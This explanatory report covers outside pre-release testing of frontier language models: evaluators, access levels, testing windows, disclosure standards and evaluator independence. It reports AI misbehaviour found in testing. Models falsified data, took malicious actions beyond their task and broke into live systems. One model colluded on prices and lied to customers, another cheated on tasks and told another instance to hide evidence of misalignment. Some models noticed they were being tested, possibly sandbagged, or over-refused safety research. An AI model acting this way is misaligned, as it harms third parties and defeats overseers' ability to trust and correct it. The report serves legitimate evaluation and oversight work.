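# Third-party risk assessment of frontier language models before release

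## What is a third-party assessment before release, and who carries it out?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test each new one for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and often let outside organisations run their own tests. These third-party evaluators include nonprofits, companies and government institutes. A third-party assessment is their judgement of whether the evidence, from their tests and from whatever else the developer shows them, supports a claim such as "this model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon".

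In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model can therefore leave the category without being changed, because newer models move the state of the art forward. They define the category by capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability is more closely related to the risk.

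### Basic terms

Training a model adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer saves many versions of these weights, called checkpoints. The launch candidate is the checkpoint the developer expects to release. Outsiders often test an earlier checkpoint. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the version tested by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, as "near-final".

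Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, monitors and account controls that a developer adds to prevent misuse. They make it harder to measure what a model can do, because a refusal can get the same score as an inability to do the task. Developers therefore sometimes give evaluators a railfree model (many developers call it "helpful-only"), a variant without trained refusals or outside filters.

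A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% when OpenAI ran the questions on it.

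A system card is the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, published around release. OpenAI published Astra's on September 3, 2026 and amended it on three later dates that month. System cards usually include short summaries of what outside evaluators found.

People use the words evaluation, assessment and audit loosely, which causes much confusion. An evaluation is one particular test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, keeps a suite of 95 narrow hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. These scores measure performance on the tasks, not whether the model is safe to release.

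An assessment uses such results to support a conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports the model's scores on several sets of hacking challenges and concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems, though the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. Developers also assess their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on an earlier judgement that the more capable Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and adds that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

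An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, with access to non-public information. For example, OpenAI states that its internal monitoring covers all tool use by Astra, including during training runs. An auditor would want to see the logs and the monitors' configuration and talk to the staff who run them, and would then report whether the statement is true, which no benchmark score could establish. Usage varies, even among specialists. Brundage and colleagues call any evaluation or verification an assessment, and reporters tend to call anyone who tests a model an auditor.

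### Who tests for what

Most outside testing falls into four areas: biological and chemical misuse, cyberattack, autonomy (including AI that does AI research) and deception by the model.

Biological risks range from a novice making a known pathogen with a model's help to an expert designing a new one. SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra, including one without biology safeguards. The tests went well beyond quiz questions. In one task, an agent had to rebuild biological AI models from their published papers. The Astra checkpoint without biology safeguards reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio also tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

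More evaluators test for cyberattack ability than for any other risk. In April 2026, OpenAI reported hacking tests of GPT-5.5 by Irregular, UK AISI and UK AISI's American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also tested the model's biological abilities. Some of the hacking tests are long simulated operations, such as UK AISI's 32-step intrusion into a company network, which GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 attempts. Irregular has models attack real software and hardware in sandboxes that are meant to have no public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

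This kind of testing has its own hazards. Irregular also works for Anthropic, and Anthropic says that a misunderstanding between the two companies left test systems with live internet access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three cases of Claude models getting into live systems at three different organisations.

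METR, a nonprofit, focuses on autonomy. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts a model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In 2025, METR also assessed catastrophic risk from GPT-5 using three threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model could contribute to a specific harm. One concerned AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. In June 2026, Anthropic included METR's testing on automated AI research in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

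Apollo Research, which looks for strategic deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo put little weight on this apparent improvement because the time was short and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test.

UK AISI also tests for misbehaviour. It has checked whether models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, sabotage safety research. For Astra, it wrote a new test, prompted by real cases in which models had attacked open-source projects. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nobody was harmed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60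 of 499 runs, for example by writing harmful code into a project unrelated to the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Smaller specialists work alongside these six. Gray Swan measured how vulnerable Astra is to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an AI agent. Four private firms, which OpenAI does not name, did red-teaming, meaning they tried to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Red-teaming can take much less work than an evaluation. By a rough estimate from 2024, an outside expert typically spent about ten hours probing a model, while a specialist team might spend 10,000 hours building its test suites.

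### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Outside testing of this kind began with GPT-4. In 2022 and early 2023, before releasing the model, OpenAI gave access to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team, which later became METR, had several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further). It never had the final version, which had a longer context and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that judging the released model reliably would require testing the final version and letting the testers fine-tune. The same team tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023.

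Governments also began assessing models that autumn. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations of frontier systems to November 2023. The United States set up a similar institute, which has been called CAISI since 2025.

From what was public, the companies made little use of these evaluators for a while. Critics complained in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since Claude 2. The only recent case they could find of a company sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing with UK AISI. They overlooked that Google had also let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and allowed them to turn its safety filters down or off.

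The reasons people gave informally were practical. Keeping an unreleased model running for outsiders was a nuisance while engineers were rebuilding the systems that served it. One lab employee reportedly thought outside evaluators were slow and worse than the lab at elicitation, which means getting the strongest possible performance out of a model. At the time, SecureBio was still hoping a lab would invite it to take part.

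OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of GPT-5, launched that year, for long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that UK AISI, Apollo Research and the firm Andon Labs had tested Claude Opus 4.6. Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

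For GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), UK AISI and Apollo Research assessed misaligned behaviour, SecureBio covered biology, Irregular covered hacking, and Gray Swan covered prompt injection. The four red-teaming firms also took part. Neither METR nor CAISI has a section in the main text of the system card. The part on AI self-improvement, where METR has the most experience, reports only OpenAI's own tests, so readers have to rely on the company's conclusion that Astra stays below its "High" threshold in that area.

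Complaints have also changed since 2024. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives the companies credit for letting outsiders test before release, but objects that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards after OpenAI said it had repaired a weakness.

### What outside testing is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, sorts third-party assessments by purpose: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

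Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun a test, review its design, or look for gaps in the argument from the results to the conclusion. Reruns can reveal mundane faults, such as a wrong setting or a biased scoring rule. Developers do make such mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI had to revise Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the original runs were misconfigured.

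Rerunning a developer's tests is not always practical for outside assessors. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious actor could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of the recommendations.

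The Frontier Model Forum uses "robustness" to describe testing the same safety claim with different methods, which the assessor chooses. Apollo's deception scenarios and UK AISI's hacking exercise for Astra are both examples. This testing is useful because a developer may well overlook the same problems when writing tests that it overlooked when training the model. The Forum suggests that a targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, and that a model near or past one may also need robustness testing.

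In supplementation, outsiders lend expertise or extra hands, mainly to do work the developer cannot easily do alone rather than to check a claim. For ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of subject-matter experts a model without guardrails and let them try their own biological scenarios. The experts then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The Forum says developers may also lack the knowledge or data to assess highly specialised and classified subjects. It also acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that their methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

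All of this mainly informs the developer's own decision, and the Forum explicitly excludes auditing in the broader sense from its account. To clear up confusion on the same point, METR explained in 2024 that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. Its work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. METR was under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. It lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its results to inform the release. Its priority was the science of evaluations, which governments, company teams or actual auditors could then use.

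METR has since published its own reports, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the one on GPT-5. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no standard for what a rigorous audit must include.

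## How does an assessment run, from first access to published report?

The assessments that developers and evaluators have described follow much the same order, though there is no fixed procedure. The two sides agree on what to test and sign a confidentiality contract. The developer then hands over one or more checkpoints, the evaluator runs its tests and sends back early findings, and the developer reviews whatever the evaluator wants to publish. SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is one of the better documented cases, because SecureBio published the dates, the access it had and the tests it chose.

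### Scope and contract

The scope depends on what the developer wants from outsiders. If it wants its own tests rerun, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests starting with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Reviewing test designs is most useful early, while the developer can still change them. Some assessments involve little or no new testing. METR (2026), for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company. SecureBio, by contrast, used its own biology tests to assess GPT-5.5.

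Evaluators can preregister an assessment by writing up the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, and getting them approved before they start work on the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which nine governments and the European Union developed for third-party evaluators and issued in July 2026, describes this as good practice.

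The contract determines what the evaluator may later reveal. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and any results an evaluator gets from them. It also includes any model snapshot that is not publicly available on the planned publication date. Results from an early snapshot can therefore stay confidential after the finished model is released, unless OpenAI approves their publication. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

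Evaluators also keep some material from developers, since a developer could train its next model on a test it has seen. Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, and the model colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs then shared the transcripts briefly, on condition that Anthropic use them only to diagnose this behaviour.

### Testing and findings

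SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9. For that week, OpenAI turned off the filter that blocks biological content in its API, the interface that other programs use to send requests to the model. The checkpoints still had their trained refusals, which affected the assessment.

SecureBio ran four question-and-answer benchmarks on the later checkpoint, with reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before answering) set very high. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, beating every human expert who had taken it, although experts often answered only some of the questions. It refused almost no questions on three of the benchmarks and about 5% on the fourth. SecureBio then gave it practical tasks that combined biology with software. On one set of nine protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little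 from the remaining runs.

In some of these refusals, the model said it could not help, suggested a harmless alternative, and then worked on the alternative in a way that also solved much of the original task. In one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned credit. An evaluator who scored every run with a refusal as zero would have missed this partial success.

Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the checkpoints. They found the refusals fairly robust, though framing a request more innocently sometimes weakened them. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards), so it could not tell whether a determined user would get past them. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern.

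Evaluators usually report preliminary findings while the developer can still act on them, but the time left can be short. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model six days later, on August 7.

Some findings lead to improvements only in a later model. UK AISI had noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and, on its own test, cut the refusal rate from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. UK AISI also found fewer refusals when it tested the new model, which refused in 26% of interactions compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. Late fixes are harder to confirm. UK AISI could not verify the repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Transformer pointed out that the evidence for it came from OpenAI's own red-teaming campaigns.

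Publication is the last step. Most readers will see only the summary in the system card. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the section on SecureBio's tests takes up less than a page (p. 27), while SecureBio's own report gives results and refusal rates for each test. For a later model, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* summarizes a longer technical report and presents results for a checkpoint described to SecureBio as the representative launch candidate. Not every evaluator publishes separately, and Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with few details of their methods.

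### Kinds of access

The most basic access is API-only, where the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers as a customer would. Turning off the filters removes the outer layer of safeguards, and a railfree model also lacks the trained refusals. If SecureBio had used a railfree model for the protein tasks, it would probably have learned much more about what GPT-5.5 could do, but nothing about how the released model refuses.

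Developers can also show evaluators the model's reasoning traces (often called its chain of thought), the text it writes while working towards an answer. These help evaluators tell whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because it was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI gave several of GPT-5's evaluators direct access to its reasoning traces, partly to catch sandbagging.

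*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only text. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. The evaluator may be able to fine-tune the model, change how it selects each token (a word or piece of a word), or see the log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token.

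Log-probabilities are useful for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can supply the dangerous answer and add up the values for its tokens:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token | the prompt and all earlier tokens)

This gives the probability of 1 in 10,000 without any sampling, but it works for only one exact wording at a time, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

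White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and use gradients, which indicate how small changes to the weights or the input would change the output. On open models, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

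Besides access to the model, evaluators may receive information about it, which Charnock and colleagues divide into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safeguards. The developer may give only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At most, the evaluator can read the full internal reports and transcripts.

They combine all this into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

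| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Several checkpoints, a railfree variant, reasoning traces, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform, brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
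| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, a malicious evaluator could misuse a model without guardrails, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions can address most of these concerns, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and APIs that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today.

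The levels are still a proposal. The main difficulty is that one kind of access often cannot replace another. An evaluator with three days does not have time to read a thousand pages of internal reports. An evaluator that cannot look inside the model may not find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), even with a complete description of the training data.

### How long evaluators get

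An assessment is usually expected to take about 20 business days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists at least 20 as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

Actual windows are much shorter. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures up to GPT-5.5 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. The table combines some of these figures with others from developers and evaluators. The weekday counts are approximate.

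| Model | Evaluator | Documented time | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 | METR, miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of testing | 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | miclchen |
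| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | SecureBio |

None of these reaches 20 days, so on time alone they all fall short of AL1, the lowest of the three levels. GPT-5 came closest. METR got its first checkpoint exactly 20 weekdays before the release, but it is unclear whether it kept access until the release. Access windows showed no sign of getting longer up to April 2026, even though the models had become far more capable.

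These durations are only roughly comparable because some measure the length of access and others the time spent testing. Many developers publish no duration. For example, red-teamers worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, but OpenAI did not say how long any one of them had access.

A short access window limits some tests more than others. SecureBio completed a broad set of biology tests in eight days because it had already built them. But evaluators with little time lose the chance to react to what they find. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. A harness is the set of prompts, tools and control logic through which a model works on a task, and a poor one can make a capable model look weak.

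Developers can fairly object that four weeks is a long time to hold up a release, and that the model may change too much in that time for the results to still apply. A short recheck at the end addresses the second objection better than shortening the whole assessment would. For example, UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to apply to the final model.

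### Why Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. A model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Developing those would have taken significant time, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment.

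Anthropic published a statement, co-written with Apollo, that nobody should treat these tests as evidence that the model was aligned or that it was not. This was useful because readers who learned that Apollo had tested the model and found nothing egregious would otherwise naturally have taken that as reassurance. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model cites external testing among its grounds for finding no dangerous misaligned goals, but by Apollo's own account, its tests cannot count towards that finding.

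UK AISI had only three working days but still reported results, partly because it asked a narrower question. It checked whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances. In its tests, Opus 4.6 brought up being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it picked correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI therefore warned that the model might behave differently given a real opportunity for sabotage.

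### When the test itself is dangerous

To find out how well a model can hack, an evaluator has to tell it to attack something, give it tools and often turn off its safeguards. If the test environment is connected to outside networks, the model can end up attacking real systems.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left hacking tests with internet access, and Claude models got into live systems at three organisations as a result. Clear instructions reduce the danger, but in UK AISI's simulated exercise an explicit ban on using the internet did not always stop Astra.

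Evaluators have to contain the model as well as instruct it. The International Network recommends that they run agents in isolated environments and disable internet access unless the task needs it. SecureBio's protein tests, for example, included web search. Without it, the tests would have shown less about what a real user could achieve.

Developers face the same problem with their own tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and evaluations. For Astra, it encrypted checkpoints and added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run. It also paused any work that did not yet comply.

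### What a report should disclose

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist of 28 items. Many are basic, such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the margin of error. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 includes much of this. Under the more demanding items, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how much time they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation.

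When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the report. They also stress that STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a bad test.

The International Network's guidance on automated tests, which applies to any subject, recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the reasoning effort and any attempts to bypass safeguards. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions to find the prompts and settings that work best, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions will make the model look better than it is.

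This guidance does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. Most of the work by Apollo, METR and Irregular therefore falls outside it. A companion post from the Canadian government, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is less technical but broader. It recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and decide separately what to tell the developer, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public. A jailbreak method, for instance, should go to the developer but not into a public report.

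*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a reporting format that shows which details are missing and whether a score comes from the developer or an independent party. It also flags when two reports give different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The format assigns no grades, so it puts pressure on developers only by making the gaps visible.

The gaps in published reports can be large. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the developers' own reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the best-documented test in each report, o3's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Opus 4's met 11 of 23 and Gemini's met 5 of 19 by the same measure. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the developers could not have followed it because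 their reports came out first. But the researchers deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, and they let the companies comment on the scores.

A missing detail can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. It had used an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report mentioned the single-answer format but didn't tell readers that this format could hide an improvement.

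All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of the developers gave a sample question, fully described how they had tried to draw out the model's best performance, or stated concretely what result would have proved their conclusions wrong.

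## How independent are the evaluators?

Evaluators cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, so none of them is fully independent. The developer often also has to approve what the evaluator publishes, and sometimes pays for the work. How much this matters depends on the terms, which differ between evaluators and even between assessments by the same evaluator.

### What independence consists of

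An evaluator can be independent in one respect and not in another. METR, for example, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but OpenAI's staff have had to approve its reports. It is therefore more useful to ask six separate questions: who pays, who controls access, who chooses the methods, who controls the text, who can block publication, and what other business or personal ties exist.

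Payment can be a fee, free use of the model, or a grant from a donor who owns shares in an AI company. An evaluator that relies on fees from a few developers has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if no fee depends on a particular result.

Developers control access to their models, which gives them leverage even over evaluators who refuse their money. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A developer can also leave an evaluator out of the next review without any open dispute, and outsiders couldn't tell why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the two sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer is less able to restrict access once the evaluators find something worrying. Such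 an agreement covers only the current review, so the developer could still exclude the evaluator from the next one.

Evaluators usually have the most freedom in choosing their methods. SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research all use their own tests. But the developer still limits that testing by deciding how much time evaluators get and which versions of the model they can test. For example, the refusals trained into the version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested spoiled one set of its protein-design tasks.

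A developer with no say over an evaluator's conclusions may still be able to block publication of the report. Even if it cannot block publication, it may have the right to remove so much evidence that readers cannot check the conclusions.

The remaining ties include shares, past jobs, job offers, consulting work and relatives. They are common in such a small field, and evaluators mostly deal with them by disclosing them.

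### The AEF-1 standard and how SecureBio applies it

The main attempt to set rules for evaluator independence is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs. AEF-1 is about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Its full title calls its requirements "minimum operating conditions", so an evaluator can meet all of them and still have considerable ties to a developer.

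SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published its own practices under the standard's five headings.

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Asks for snapshots as close as possible to the released configuration, and for others without filters or safety training. Tells readers which ones it had, and whether its access was too limited to judge something relevant |
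| Conflicts of interest | Asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments. Discloses which in every public report. Never accepts funding that depends on the results |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and write-up in its own reports. Lets developers read these in advance to point out confidential business information |
| Transparent methods and results | Reports the tests, tools, settings and results, and how long it had access |
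| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property. Gives developers no authority to redact unfavourable findings. Indicates whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions |

Under the part on conflicts of interest, the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2), and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts (section 2.4). Item 3 of section 2.4 covers equity stakes, including a stake that a competing developer holds in the evaluator. Item 5 covers people working on the evaluation who also work for the developer or one of its direct competitors, though disclosing this conflict doesn't remove it.

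SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1, mostly to stop developers from gaming its tests. It keeps holdout sets, tasks it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on these tasks and the rest. A much higher score on the shared tasks would suggest that the model had seen them in training. SecureBio puts canary strings (distinctive text that makes leaks easier to trace) into its evaluations. It forbids developers to train on any part of the tests. When it runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics, so that they cannot target particular questions.

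When public disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

These are SecureBio's rules for itself, though, and a developer's contract may give the developer more power than the rules suggest. One of the excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with evaluators requires them to get written approval before publishing. The excerpts do not name the evaluators. If SecureBio signed similar terms, it could refuse to publish a misleadingly trimmed report, but it might not have the right to publish the full one.

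### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR is unusually frank about the terms of its evaluation. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to the review, and made no other changes that it considered problematic. It could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that was by then public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore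 warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024) gave a similar warning about METR's earlier work.

OpenAI's right to block publication of its non-public information probably covered much of what mattered in METR's report. METR did not trust its own time-horizon measurement because Sol cheated on so many tasks. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It based its view of the misalignment risk partly on incidents that OpenAI had told it about. Unless OpenAI had made this information public, it could have stopped METR from publishing either conclusion.

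OpenAI allowed METR to publish some unflattering findings. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated on the same harness, including attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. This is decent evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a finding that threatened a release, since METR's overall conclusions about Sol were reassuring. Published reports also cannot show how often developers block reports entirely, because the public might never learn that a blocked report existed.

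METR doesn't object to the arrangement. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and check that a report does not reveal them by accident. It also wants to try out methods for third-party evaluation now, without the friction of formal oversight. This is a reasonable position for an organisation whose priority is the science of evaluations, but it means somebody else would have to provide the oversight.

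OpenAI's published terms are somewhat broader than METR's informal understanding, because the company reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Correcting errors is useful, but a developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about whether a statement is an error or an interpretation the developer dislikes. Another contract excerpt makes the agreement's own terms confidential. An evaluator who signed the agreement would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to, which makes notes like METR's harder to write.

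### METR's terms with Anthropic

METR worked under three different arrangements with Anthropic in autumn 2026. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research and drafted a summary for the system card. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's case that the risk from misaligned models was low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

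| METR's work | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve the post, and legally block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR kept its conclusions and tone |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit METR's summary | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes and kept its conclusions |
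| AI research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | METR published its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |

A developer's veto over a review does not necessarily prevent strong criticism. On paper, Anthropic had the most power over the review of its risk report, including a veto, yet it let Jurkovic and colleagues publish their judgment that the risk report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

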